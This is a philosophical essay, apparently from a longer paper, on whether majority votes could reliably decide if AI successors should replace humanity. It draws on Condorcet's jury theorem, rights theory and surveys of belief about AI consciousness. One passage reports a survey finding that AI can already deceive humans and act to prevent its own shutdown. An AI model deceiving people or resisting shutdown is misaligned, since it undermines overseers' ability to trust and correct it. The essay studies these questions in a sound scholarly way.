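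*Barnette* helps opponents of succession less than it seems to. Jackson was interpreting a constitution that Americans can amend, so the legal right does depend on votes, though an amendment needs larger majorities and takes longer. In a footnote, he also accepted that the nation may conscript its citizens, which gives the majority some power even over their lives. And he stressed that the children's refusal to salute did not conflict with anyone else's rights. Refusing to die for a successor is similar, since it leaves other people free to make their own choice. But if one person could stop humanity from handing over power, she would be deciding for everyone else.

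### Which wrongs would remain

How much the rights reply rules out depends on what succession would do to people. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) considers four possible reasons extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological traumas. Finneron-Burns assesses these reasons using contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, only objections that individuals could make on their own behalf count. She concludes that only the last two reasons qualify, because people who are never born can't object and civilisation isn't a person.

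If successors or their makers killed people, the objection would be as strong as it is against any other killing. If people lived on under machines that made every important decision, they would lose control. Finneron-Burns's list concerns extinction, so it doesn't cover this loss, but a contractualist could easily add it. People would lose the right to take part in making the laws, which Waldron calls "the right of rights" in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*. One person's share of that control is tiny, and many people have no real share now. Still, someone who loses an election can try again at the next one, which wouldn't be possible under permanent machine rule.

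People's projects would also suffer. A winemaker may plant vines that he expects his great-grandchildren to harvest, and a linguist may record a dying language so that somebody can speak it again. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the human species will come from attachments and projects like these among its last few generations. He calls such reasons partial and thinks they may eventually conflict with an impartial duty to end the species. But people can have a reason to want something without having a right to it. If the winemaker's children all decide not to have children, his project fails but nobody has wronged him. The project would also fail if someone secretly sterilised his children, but that person would have wronged them, and perhaps him too.

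Suppose that nobody kills or forces anyone. People hand over one job after another because machines do the work better. They have fewer children because they prefer to spend their time otherwise, and after two centuries the last few humans die old and well cared for. On Finneron-Burns's view, the only remaining objection would be any distress the last generations felt, so there would be none if they were content. A rights theorist may still think this would be a terrible loss, but she would then be judging worth, the question she had set aside. She could also ask how free the choices were. A couple who couldn't afford a child because machines had outbid people for land and energy would not have freely chosen to be childless.

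Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the assumption that merely possible people have no claims. If they are right, even a peaceful and voluntary extinction might wrong the people who would otherwise have been born. But this argument could also count against opponents of succession, because AI successors are merely possible too. If possible beings can have a claim to exist, perhaps the successors have one, and there might be far more of them.

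Another way to avoid the charge of extinction is to count the successors as human. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, notes that philosophers use the word in many ways and have not agreed on what it means. On a broad definition, a civilisation of machines that had learned from human writing might count as human, and humanity would then have survived. This might comfort someone who worries about the loss of civilisation, but it makes no difference to the people the machines kill.

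### Could votes track rights as well?

The rights theorist writes as if everybody knows which rights people have, but people disagree about whether the unborn have any, whether machines could have any, and whether anyone has a right to have humans go on ruling. If these questions have true answers, an epistemic democrat can put them to a vote too. She can ask voters directly whether the permission claim is true, and treat a large majority as evidence of the answer.

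The best source for this reply is Waldron (2006), *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*. Waldron assumes a society that is committed to rights but disagrees about what they are. Somebody has to settle the disagreement, and judges also settle their disagreements by voting. For example, the Supreme Court declared by six votes to three that fundamental rights depend on no elections, three years after it had reached the opposite result in an earlier flag case by eight to one. Waldron also argues that calling someone a rights-bearer expresses some confidence in that person's ability to think responsibly about moral questions that involve his own interests. It would be strange to have that confidence in people but not let them judge what their rights are.

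Condorcet would have trusted ordinary voters with almost exactly the subjects that Jackson wanted to keep from them. He thought that large assemblies would be too ignorant and prejudiced to judge many questions, and that pure democracy would suit only a people more enlightened than any known to history. For any other people, he would have limited assemblies to decisions about security, liberty and property, because on these "a direct personal interest can adequately enlighten all minds" (quoted by Waldron in Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, 1989).

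His reasoning supports a vote on only part of the question of succession. People know a good deal about what it would mean to lose their homes, their work or their say in their own affairs, but their interests are a much worse guide to what they owe others, including any successors that could have rights.

This reply partly succeeds. If majorities judge rights reliably, then a large majority vote that people have a right not to be displaced would be good evidence that they do. If a large majority denied that right, this would be evidence against the rights theorist, who couldn't dismiss the result as answering a different question.

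But finding out that someone has a right doesn't give you the power to waive it for her. A surveyor can work out where Ruth's garden ends, probably better than she can, but he can't sell it, even if a thousand other surveyors agree with him.

Suppose that 90% of voters judge that each person has a right not to be displaced, and that on a second ballot 90% agree to waive theirs. The second vote permits the successors to displace only the people who agreed, so the other 10% still have the right that the first vote confirmed. The more reliable the majority's judgment is, the harder it is to justify overriding the 10%, because the first vote is then stronger evidence that displacing them would wrong them.

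Ruth can keep her cello while her neighbours sell theirs, but she can't keep her share in government if they hand the government over. If handing it over required everybody's consent, one person could overrule eight billion. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century philosopher of popular sovereignty, saw a similar problem in Poland, where a single member of parliament could block a decision. Pozas Loyo (2014), in *Rousseau's Supermajoritarian Justification of Majority Rule*, quotes him as saying that this veto had once guaranteed public liberty but had become an instrument of oppression. Waldron and others have read Rousseau as a thorough majoritarian, but Pozas Loyo argues that he thought majority rule legitimate for ordinary laws only because it was limited. On that reading, his case for majority rule wouldn't cover a permanent end to human rule, which would hardly be an ordinary law.

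There are compromises between a veto for everyone and a bare majority. Levinson (2012), in *Rights and Votes*, observes that a society can protect vulnerable groups either by forbidding certain outcomes or by giving those groups more power over the decision. A handover could require a majority on every continent, for example, or later voters could be given the power to reverse it. Either rule would make the decision fairer, but the people who voted against it still wouldn't have consented. Extra voting power also does little for infants and people not yet born, who would live with the result longest.

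### How much value it would take

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, think all this gives rights too much weight. In *Libertarianism Without Foundations*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel answers Nozick's point about separate people. He says we don't have to believe in a social entity to think that harm to ten people is worse than similar harm to one. We only have to believe what most people already believe. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, Arneson (2011) grants that the separateness of persons may show that rights resist trade-offs to some extent, but accuses Nozick of sliding from there to the claim that rights never give way.

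Nozick says in a footnote that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether constraints hold when the alternative is "catastrophic moral horror". Dworkin allows that a government may override a right to prevent a catastrophe. If a violinist had a heart attack and no ambulance could come, few people would blame the orchestra for taking Ruth's car without asking. A successionist can therefore argue that rights yield when enough is at stake, and that a galaxy full of blissful minds is enough.

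This is a serious reply, but it requires much more than the claim that successors would be worth having. If only very large gains can override rights, we also need to know how much better the successors' world would be, and a yes-or-no vote on whether it would be better doesn't show that. Mogensen makes a similar point about efforts to prevent human extinction in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Even if we are confident that survival is good, the priority those efforts deserve may depend on exactly how good it is.

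Under Condorcet's assumptions, a larger majority is more likely to be right, but its size doesn't show that the difference between the two worlds is larger. Four billion people could correctly judge that a world of successors would be better, even if it would be only very slightly better.

The consequentialist also has to consider how much would be gained if the majority were right and how much would be lost if it were wrong, and the voters were never asked about these amounts. Suppose that, given the vote, there is a 99% chance that the successors' world would be better than ours by one unit of value and a 1% chance that it would be worse by 200 units, perhaps because the machines turn out to feel nothing. The expected change is 0.99 − 2, or about −1, so a consequentialist who goes by expected value should oppose succession even though she is almost sure that the majority is right. With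 other numbers, she should support it even if it would probably turn out badly.

Even a huge gain wouldn't justify displacing people if there were another way to get it. The orchestra could raise the money to buy the girl a good cello. Similarly, if machines could flourish around other stars while humans kept the Earth, most of the value might be available without displacing anyone. The successionist's case is strongest if humanity is about to die out anyway, but then successors could inherit the planet without displacing anyone or violating anyone's rights.

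A stricter consequentialist would say that any net gain is enough, without a threshold. The permission claim would then follow from the worth claim, as long as the comparison included every available option and all the fear and death caused by the replacement. She would also have to accept, at least in principle, that it is permissible to kill any of the voters painlessly if someone slightly happier takes their place. The successors, too, would have to be replaced if something better became available.

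### Deciding for oneself

The vote could still be useful if replacement is a question of rights. Ruth has no duty to do what the orchestra thinks best, but its vote might convince her that the girl is even more gifted than she had realised, and she might then decide to lend the girl the cello. People who had the right to refuse a successor could use a majority's verdict in the same way. A couple might consider it when deciding whether to have a child, and a man might consider it when deciding whether to let a machine run his business after him. The decision would be theirs, but they would still have good reason to want to know what they were refusing. How much they could learn from the verdict depends on whether the question put to the voters has a right answer.

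## Whether there is a fact for the votes to track

Suppose a town votes on what to call its new bridge and on whether the bridge can carry a forty-tonne lorry. No name is correct until the townspeople choose one, but whether the bridge can carry the lorry doesn't depend on how they vote.

Condorcet's theorem applies to the vote about the lorry but not to the vote about the name. The theorem requires voters to be better than chance at picking the correct option, and in the vote about the name no option is correct.

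The correct answer also has to exist before the vote. If the majority's choice became correct because the majority had chosen it, majorities would always be right, but so would a single person voting alone, and adding voters would not improve accuracy. Williams (2025) notes in *Does this democracy work?* that a referendum and an election can give different answers to the same question, and that on this view both would be correct.

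The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the reliance on such facts "the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems", but allows several kinds of fact. When logicians vote on whether an argument is valid, the correct answer depends on logic. When climate experts predict the temperature in 2100, it also depends on how the world is. When a parliament votes on whether to spend more on health, it depends on what is worth having as well. In each case, the correct answer must not depend on who votes, how they deliberate or how the votes are counted.

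### Several questions in one

The claim that AI successors would be worth having is more like the health budget than the lorry. It depends partly on very hard factual questions about what they would do, such as whether they would keep the peace among themselves and honour promises to any humans who remained. It also depends on whether they would feel anything. If there is a fact about whether a bat feels pain, there is presumably one about whether a machine does.

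The remaining questions are about value, such as whether a machine's happiness counts as much as a person's, and whether it matters in itself that humans carry on, apart from anything they enjoy or achieve. Anyone who doubts that there is a correct answer for the vote to track probably has these questions in mind.

Being right about facts is a poor guide to being right about values. Williams points out that experts who agree on the facts often differ in their values, so at best only some of them have the values right. He therefore thinks it would be very controversial to infer that voters are reliable about justice because they are reliable about things we can check. Voters who predicted the behaviour of AI systems very well might still be very bad at judging whether that behaviour was worth anything.

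Combining the parts causes trouble too. Suppose that three voters agree that succession would be an improvement only if the successors would behave well, would be conscious and would matter as much as people do. They answer as follows:

| | Would they behave well? | Would they be conscious? | Would they matter as much? | So would succession be better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | no |
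| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

A majority answers yes to every part, which implies that succession would be better, but all three voters reject succession.

Suppose that the true answer to each of the three parts is yes, and that each voter has a 0.6 chance of getting each part right, independently of the other parts. Her chance of getting all three right, and so of voting for succession, is 0.216. With millions of independent voters, the majority would almost certainly be right about each part but wrong about the whole. A defender of the vote should therefore want separate ballots on the parts, even though most people would find a single question more natural.

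### If there are moral facts

Goodin and Spiekermann suggest that jury theorems could apply to politics on any of three accounts of what makes a moral judgment correct. Schamberger argues that the theorem fails on all three.

He begins with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which don't depend on what anyone believes or wants. If discrimination against women is wrong, it is wrong even in a society where everyone approves of it. Such facts shouldn't change from one election or country to the next. So if voters usually met the theorem's conditions, democracies would nearly always reach the same decisions. If twenty large parliaments were each right 99% of the time, as the theorem allows, and their errors were unrelated, all twenty would answer the same question correctly more than four times in five.

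Real parliaments don't behave like this. Some have legalised same-sex marriage, active euthanasia and certain drugs while others have refused, and majority opinion within a country often changes. Schamberger concludes that if realism is true, democracies don't generally meet the theorem's conditions. Their voters may be no better than chance at finding moral facts, or some other condition may fail.

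A great advantage of his argument is that it doesn't require us to know which parliaments are right. Williams compares assessing an electorate to checking a thermometer. To know whether the thermometer is accurate, you need to know the water's temperature, but to know that, you need an accurate thermometer. Disagreement partly solves this problem, because if two thermometers in the same pan read 40 and 90 degrees, at least one of them is wrong.

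Schamberger thinks the best objection is probably that countries' circumstances differ. A rich country in a slump may be right to spend more, while a country deep in debt would be wrong to. Legalising same-sex marriage too early might provoke a backlash in one place and not in another. He accepts that circumstances matter, but doubts that they explain most of the disagreement. If British and American legislators swapped seats after living in each other's countries long enough to know them well, he expects that the British would spend more on health care and cut prison sentences, and that the Americans would push British policy the other way. This is only a conjecture, but it is hard to believe that they would all adopt their hosts' views.

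The objection is even weaker for AI successors. A tax can suit Norway and not Nigeria, but if machines replaced humanity everywhere, people in both countries would be judging the same future. If countries voted separately and split evenly, their different circumstances could hardly make both sides right.

Another objection is that democracies are young and may agree in the end. More and more countries have legalised same-sex marriage, and Schamberger, writing in 2021, knew of no parliament that had reversed its own decision to do so. But he sees much less agreement on taxes and welfare, where policy often swings back when the government changes. He adds that democracies can converge on a mistake. Many have recently turned towards nationalism and tighter asylum rules, which he presumes most political philosophers regard as moral decline. An epistemic democrat could fairly ask why the philosophers'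 opinion should count for more than that of several electorates. Still, he is right that agreement isn't proof, since electorates can share the same error.

A worldwide vote on succession might show the agreement that Schamberger finds missing elsewhere, with almost every country voting no. But every voter would be human, and loyalty to humanity could lead them to vote no whether or not the successors' world would be better.

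Some defenders would settle for the weaker claim that democracies are right more often than other governments. They could point out that democracies disagree with each other less than dictatorships do. Schamberger grants this but replies that democracies still disagree far too much for the theorem to support even the weaker claim. The weaker claim would also be little help with succession, because someone deciding whether to believe the majority learns little from knowing that a dictator would have judged worse.

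A defender might also say that the public's acceptance of a law is itself a moral reason to adopt it, so countries with different opinions should sometimes have different laws. Schamberger replies that this could explain minor differences, but popularity doesn't make an unjust law correct. The same seems true of succession. A handover that people welcomed would be better than one they dreaded, but their approval wouldn't make up for successors that felt nothing and achieved nothing of value.

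None of this proves that a vote on successors would fail. Schamberger disputes the general claim that real democracies tend to be right, but he allows that legislators in some countries, or on some subjects, may be competent. Disagreement doesn't make voting pointless either. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* applies jury theorems to such disputes and finds that a group is still more competent than its average member as long as the members depend on one another only moderately. Majority support can then be some evidence for a disputed claim, though a group can be more competent than its average member and still judge poorly.

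Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Schamberger. Hannon's *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* defends epistemic democracy against two other objections, but assumes for the sake of argument that there are political truths.

### If people make morality

A defender of the vote could give up moral realism. Under what Goodin and Spiekermann call conventionalism, a decision is correct if the community's prevailing values recommend it. Under majoritarianism, it is correct if it is right from the majority's point of view. Either standard can exist before a vote, and a good survey might discover what it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry agrees that a moral fact constructed by a society would suit a jury theorem, provided the society constructed it before making the decision.

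Schamberger objects that voters are unlikely to be both competent and sincere by these standards. In a jury theorem, sincere voters vote for the option they believe is correct. If "correct" means "in line with the community's values", a legislator who follows her own conscience isn't trying to find the correct answer, and will vote for it only by luck. Another legislator may judge the community's values very well but vote with his party anyway. Some legislators try to follow the public's values or the polls, but many don't, so the count combines answers to different questions.

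Schamberger takes the name for this, the "mixed-motivation problem", from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. It could make a vote on succession badly misleading. Imagine 100 voters:

- Thirty want successors because they expect an easier life under them, but think the world as a whole would be worse. They vote for what they want, which is yes.
- Thirty think the world would be better, but would hate to live in it. They vote for what they think is best, which is also yes.
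- Forty don't want successors and don't think the world would be better. They vote no.

Succession wins by 60 votes to 40, although 70 voters don't want it and 70 don't think it would make the world better.

Schamberger mainly discusses members of parliament, who have to guess what the public thinks. A referendum avoids some of that difficulty. He cites versions of the jury theorem by Nicholas Miller and by List and Spiekermann in which each voter only has to recognise what is correct from her own point of view. This is easier, but every voter has to do it. If some vote for what suits them and others for what they think is good for the world, the problem returns.

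Conventionalism has a further difficulty with succession, because few communities have any values about whether a civilisation of machines would be a worthy heir, although most have fairly settled ones about murder, inheritance and the treatment of guests. People might form such values during the campaign, perhaps with help from companies that want to build the successors. But then the process of deciding would have created the standard, and the theorem requires a standard that doesn't depend on that process. It is also unclear whose conventions would count, since communities differ, and the successors' own conventions, if they had any, would probably favour succession.

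Both views also make it hard to criticise a majority. Schamberger points out that their supporters can say that a decision misrepresents the community's values, or what most people think, but not that the community or the majority is mistaken. If most people came to favour replacing humanity, a majoritarian would have to accept that decision as correct. Torres would surely still object. Faggella can't be a majoritarian either, since he admits that most people disagree with him but doesn't conclude that he is wrong.

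### Preferring one's own kind

Some opponents of succession prefer humanity because it is theirs, much as people prefer their own families. They don't claim that a world of humans would be better by any neutral standard. A woman would not let anyone kill or sterilise her brothers to make room for cleverer, kinder and happier men. She thinks she may prefer her brothers even if they are no better than other people, and she doesn't expect strangers to share her preference.

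If preferences like this are reasonable, the correct answer may depend on who is judging. At a school sports day, each parent may hope their own child wins the race, and none of them is mistaken. Counting their hopes would show which child had the most relatives there, but it wouldn't show which child ought to win.

In a vote on succession, however, all the voters are human. If each of them asks whether humans have good reason to prefer humanity, the question may have one answer for all of them, and a jury theorem could apply to it. But an electorate of machines could ask the same question about machines, reach the opposite verdict and be equally correct. A human majority would then be evidence of what humans have reason to prefer. It wouldn't show that the successors' world would be worse, which an opponent of the worth claim needs to show.

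A successionist can reply that having a preference doesn't make it reasonable. People seem to have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, for example, and they are right to resist it. Many have preferred their own race and were wrong to act on it. The opponent can answer that she isn't asking to harm anyone, since beings that don't exist yet lose nothing when she declines to make way for them. They disagree about whether loyalty to humanity is more like love of family or more like prejudice, and that question may have a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is judging. A careful ballot would include a separate question: "Is it reasonable to prefer that humans carry on, even if a world of successors would be better?" Without it, nobody could tell how many no votes were judgments that successors would be worse and how many expressed loyalty to humanity.

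### What voters think they are answering

Rousseau wanted citizens to vote on what would be good for everyone, not simply for what they wanted, and *Before and After Epistemic Democracy* (Horn, 2025) accordingly treats the general will as a matter of individual judgments about the common good. Horn himself thinks elections are about preferences. He imagines a ballot paper that asks which candidate is most likely to produce the greatest total well-being over the next four years. He says many voters would silently replace this question with whom they would like to win.

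Horn also distinguishes two senses in which a result can be correct. An epistemic democrat calls a result correct if it selects the policy that is actually better. Horn himself calls a result correct if the procedure was fair and the officials counted accurately, and he calls an individual vote correct if it reflects what the voter wants. A vote on succession could easily be correct in Horn's sense without showing whether successors would be worth having.

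There is some evidence that voters are less self-absorbed than he suggests. A person who stays at home on election day leaves the decision to her neighbours. She has more reason to do this when they are well informed, but only if they share her aims rather than being her rivals. McMurray tested this in *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?* (2025), using surveys from American presidential election years between 1948 and 2020. He compared people who were equally well informed but lived in different states or voted in different years. If a tenth of a person's peers went from poorly informed to well informed, her chance of voting fell by an estimated 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

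McMurray concludes that voters act as if they were searching together for good policies and might be wrong about which ones are good. That would make them more like Rousseau's citizens than Horn's. But people can search together for something that doesn't exist, so the finding doesn't show that there is a correct answer. The finding also comes from ordinary elections, and people might be less willing to set their own wishes aside when voting on whether machines should replace them.

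For some decisions, voters should report what people want. Dworkin calls an issue "choice-sensitive" if the correct solution depends essentially on what the members of the community prefer. In an example that Horn reports, a town choosing between a new sports centre and a new road can find the right answer, more or less, by counting preferences. But whether the state may execute a murderer doesn't depend on how many people would like it to. Dworkin calls such issues "choice-insensitive" and thinks courts are better suited to them.

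Whether AI successors would be worth having depends partly on what people want. If people would hate to live under machines, that is a large part of what would make such a life bad for them, and a vote is a reasonable way to find out whether they would hate it. But no number of votes could make a machine conscious, and whether its happiness matters doesn't seem to depend on how many people want it to. A vote only on the question "Do you want AI successors?" would therefore be a good way to measure human preferences, but a poor way to learn whether the machines would be conscious or whether their happiness would matter.

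### Replace, coexist or wait

The options on the ballot also affect which answer is correct. Replacement might be correct if the only alternative were for humans to carry on without advanced AI, but incorrect if the ballot also included coexistence.

An option to wait changes the meaning of "correct" more deeply. Imagine walkers coming down a mountain in thick fog. One short path leads home in ten minutes and another leads over a cliff, but the walkers can't tell which is which. A long path will get them home in two hours. The best path is certainly one of the short ones, but they would be foolish to take either.

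"Correct" can therefore mean best in fact, or most sensible given what people know. Sensible voters would always choose the long path, although voters who could perfectly identify the best path never would. On a ballot about succession, delay is the long path. Someone might think that replacement would probably turn out best and still vote to wait fifty years, because a mistake would be irreversible. If replacement is in fact best, her vote is wrong by the first standard but right by the second. A large majority for delay would be good evidence that people think they know too little, but hardly any evidence about whether successors would be worth having.

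### When the evidence can't settle it

Even if the question is clear and has a correct answer, the evidence may not be enough to reveal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this underdetermination. A criminal jury may hear everything anyone could discover about a case, interpret it perfectly, and still convict an innocent man because the evidence happened to point to him. More jurors wouldn't help, because they would have the same evidence. If the best possible reading of the evidence is right in 70% of such cases, an ideal jury will be right 70% of the time, whether it has twelve members or four billion.

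Mathematics is different, because logic alone fixes whether a conjecture is true. The facts can't leave the answer open, although mathematicians voting on it may still get it wrong. Machine consciousness may be much more like the criminal trial. Suppose that on one theory anything that processes information in the right way is conscious, and on another only living things are. A machine that had learned from human writing might describe its joys and sorrows movingly, but we would expect that on either theory, so its descriptions would give us no reason to prefer one over the other.

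Researchers may find evidence that distinguishes between such theories. If they don't, even voters who reasoned perfectly could all be wrong about whether the successors would feel anything, and they might never be able to discover the mistake. The entry mentions a stronger kind of underdetermination, in which no future evidence settles the matter either. A civilisation of machines could describe itself as happy for a million years without feeling anything.

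When jurors can't tell whether a defendant is guilty, they acquit him, because it is worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. The acquittal isn't evidence that he is innocent. Voters who couldn't tell whether successors would be conscious would need a similar rule, and they might well decide to refuse succession until they knew more. Their majority would show which mistake they feared more, but not whether the successors would be conscious. Where evidence does help answer the question, the value of the vote depends on how well ordinary people would judge that evidence.

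## Whether voters would be right more often than wrong

Condorcet's theorem supports a majority's verdict on AI successors only if the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong about them. If she is slightly more likely to be wrong, every increase in the number of voters makes a wrong verdict more likely. The table gives the probability of a correct majority when voters judge independently and all have the same competence:

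| Voters | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.49 | Competence 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 101 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 1,001 | 0.74 | 0.26 | under 0.001 |
| 10,001 | 0.98 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

A voter who is right 49% of the time does nearly as well as a coin flip, but the majority in a town of 10,000 such voters is right only about 2% of the time. Goodin and Spiekermann (2012) note in *Epistemic aspects of representative government* that it would then be better to pick one voter at random and let her decide for everybody. Flipping a coin would be better still, as would doing the opposite of what the majority chose.

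The count doesn't show which column of the table applies. Suppose a large electorate splits 60 to 40. Goodin and Estlund (2004) point out in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that, under Condorcet's assumptions, the voters' competence must be close to either 0.6 or 0.4. They suggest asking which figure is easier to believe. People who generally trust others' judgment will choose 0.6, and will be more confident after a split of 70 to 30, since a competence of 0.3 would be remarkably low. Whether they should extend that trust to a vote on AI successors depends on whether anything could lead most people to the same mistake.

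### Worse than a coin

Goodin and Spiekermann think it is hard for voters to do worse than chance, since even an ignorant voter can guess. For a large group to do worse, its members would have to know the right answer and deliberately vote against it, or something would have to mislead them all. Goodin and Spiekermann treat both cases as failures of independence. But something that misleads most people on a question also lowers their chance of being right on it to below one half.

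In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund argues that a person can easily do worse than a coin flip. People's views are more or less systematic, and a bad system can produce wrong answers again and again. If a society is racist or sexist, its voters may well do worse than a coin on questions about race or sex.

Goodin and Spiekermann could accept all this, since they allow for a common factor that leads people astray. They disagree with Estlund about how often that happens. On succession, Estlund seems closer to the truth, because few voters would come to the question with no ideas about it. They would have seen films about murderous robots, heard sermons about the soul, or spent hours talking to a friendly chatbot. These influences would make them either better or worse at judging the question than someone guessing at random.

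The influences wouldn't have to be strong, either. Williams observes that defenders of the jury theorem usually assume only that voters are slightly better than chance, so a deceptive campaign needs to fool very few of them. If 51 voters in every 100 would have judged correctly, misleading two of them would make the majority wrong.

In a handbook chapter called *Jury Theorems*, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann argue that systematic error is unstable, because a voter who realises that she is usually wrong can reverse all her judgments and become usually right. But to realise this, she has to discover her mistakes. Someone who was wrong about the worth of successors might never find out, or might find out too late to vote again.

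Even a good reasoner can be a poor judge of some ballots. Suppose voters choose between one very specific future, in which ten billion successors of a particular design run the world from orbit and leave the land to humans, and any other future. Most sensible people would think the specific future unlikely to be best, so they would vote against it even if it was. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this Estlund's "disjunction problem", and reply that it arises only when one option is much more specific than the other. A ballot on succession could easily be like that if it concerned the machines that one company proposed to build. Voters would then be very likely to reject the proposal whether it was good or bad.

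### If we knew nothing about the voters

Nobody can test every voter, so the mathematician Álvaro Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asked how likely the theorem's conclusion is to hold if we start with no evidence about voters' competence.

If each voter's chance of being right is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each person and averaging one half, some voters will almost always be right and others almost always wrong. Romaniega proves that in this case, with probability 1, the majority's reliability does not approach certainty as the electorate grows.

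This happens because good and bad judges largely cancel out. One side will have a small surplus by luck, but as voters are added, the surplus grows no faster than the random variation in how they vote. If each voter's chance of being right is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, there is about a two-thirds chance that the majority of a large electorate will be right between 25% and 75% of the time. The chance that it will be right more than 99% of the time is only about one in 2,000. These figures are the same for a million voters as for four billion.

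If the numbers average slightly more than one half, the majority's reliability instead approaches certainty, again with probability 1. If they average slightly less, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. Romaniega therefore calls the jury theorem a "double-edged sword".

His proof shows that anyone who wants to rely on a majority needs evidence that voters are more likely to be right than wrong, and can't assume it because nobody has shown the opposite. It doesn't show that voters are incompetent. An epistemic democrat could cite as some evidence the fact that people get through most days without disaster, but this concerns everyday judgements, such as how to cross a road or choose friends, and may not carry over to judging the worth of a civilisation of machines.

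A more serious objection is that people don't acquire their competence separately. Voters who grow up with the same prejudice will all be worse judges of the questions it affects. Romaniega also considers the case in which every voter has the same competence. If that competence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the theorem's conclusion has a 50% chance of holding. A vote by billions would then be almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, and we wouldn't know which. This is probably the better model for succession, because many beliefs that could mislead people about machines are widely shared.

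### What people know about the machines

Evidence about real people might show which way they lean, but pollsters don't appear to have asked the public directly, in 2025 or 2026, whether it would be good for worthy AI to replace humanity. The nearest questions are about fear. For example, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race, while 45% are not very concerned or not concerned at all. The question covers nuclear weapons as much as AI, and someone who dreads extinction may still think that what came afterwards would be wonderful.

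Other surveys have asked about things a voter would need to judge, including whether machines will ever feel anything. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. By subjective experience they meant having one's own point of view on the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median answers were:

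| Probability that... | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| an AI system had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| one will have it by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| one will have it by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| no AI system ever will | 10% | 25% |
| we could tell if one did | 60% | 60% |

Answers varied widely around the medians in both groups. For 2100, the standard deviation was 34 percentage points among the researchers and 36 among the public. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100% would have had a standard deviation of only 29, so many people in each group must have answered close to one end or the other, and many will have been confidently wrong whatever happens by 2100.

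The researchers disagreed among themselves almost as much as the public did, so we can't use their answers to check the public's. Neither group had much confidence that we could tell whether an AI system had experiences. Both leaned slightly towards thinking we could, but their answers were so close to 50% that Dreksler and colleagues take them as a sign that people were unsure.

The public and the researchers disagreed about which tasks require subjective experience, and this might matter a great deal in a vote. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. The researchers were asked about the same tasks and several others, and most of them didn't think that any required it. If the researchers are right, many voters would become more confident that machines had feelings as the machines got better at these jobs, whether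 or not the machines had any. If the public is right, success at these jobs would be evidence of feelings, and most of the researchers would miss it.

People's knowledge of what AI can do is easier to test. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It asked whether AI could already do various things, would be able to within a certain time, or never would. Just under half correctly said that AI could already deceive humans, and even fewer knew that it could already act to prevent its own shutdown.

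The survey had six possible answers, including "not sure", so a person who chose at random would have been right one time in six. A share of correct answers just below one half therefore doesn't show that competence in a yes-or-no vote would be below one half. People who said they weren't sure hadn't made a mistake, either. Suppose that 48% had answered correctly, 20% had been unsure and 32% had been wrong. A yes-or-no vote would have gone the right way by three to two if the unsure people hadn't voted, but the wrong way if they had all assumed that AI couldn't deceive anyone.

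The survey also scored people out of 16 on what they knew about AI's abilities. Of those who scored at least 12, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored 7 or less. But among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, a much more permissive view than the high scorers tended to take. It is therefore unclear from the survey whether a better-informed public would be more opposed to successors.

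People can even dispute which answers are right. Bryson Gillette describes people as recognising that AI can't experience genuine emotions. That may well be true, but nobody has a test that establishes it, so a survey can't measure how many people are right about what a chatbot feels.

Poor quiz scores don't prove that people would vote badly, however. Estlund mentions that parents also do rather poorly when pollsters ask about raising healthy and educated children, but thinks they might still make good decisions. This is plausible, but parents get constant feedback. A father who has never read a book about nutrition soon notices when his daughter is hungry. Voters would have no similar way to discover that they had misjudged a civilisation that didn't exist yet.

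People can compare their expectations of AI progress with what actually happened, and many expected too little. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a slight majority of Americans said AI had developed faster than they expected. If the same people had voted a few years earlier on whether AI would come this far so soon, most would presumably have said no. Errors like these don't cancel out, because they are in the same direction, and a larger group with the same expectations would have been even more likely to get it wrong.

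It's less clear how such an error would affect a vote on successors. People who underestimate AI may vote no because they fail to imagine how rich the successors' lives could be, or yes because they fail to imagine how badly the machines could go wrong.

### How the question changes the answer

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) provides some of the best evidence about how ordinary people judge human extinction, from studies of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. In a preliminary study, 78% of the 183 American participants said that extinction would be bad. The main experiments tested whether people thought it would be uniquely bad, meaning far worse than a catastrophe that humanity could recover from.

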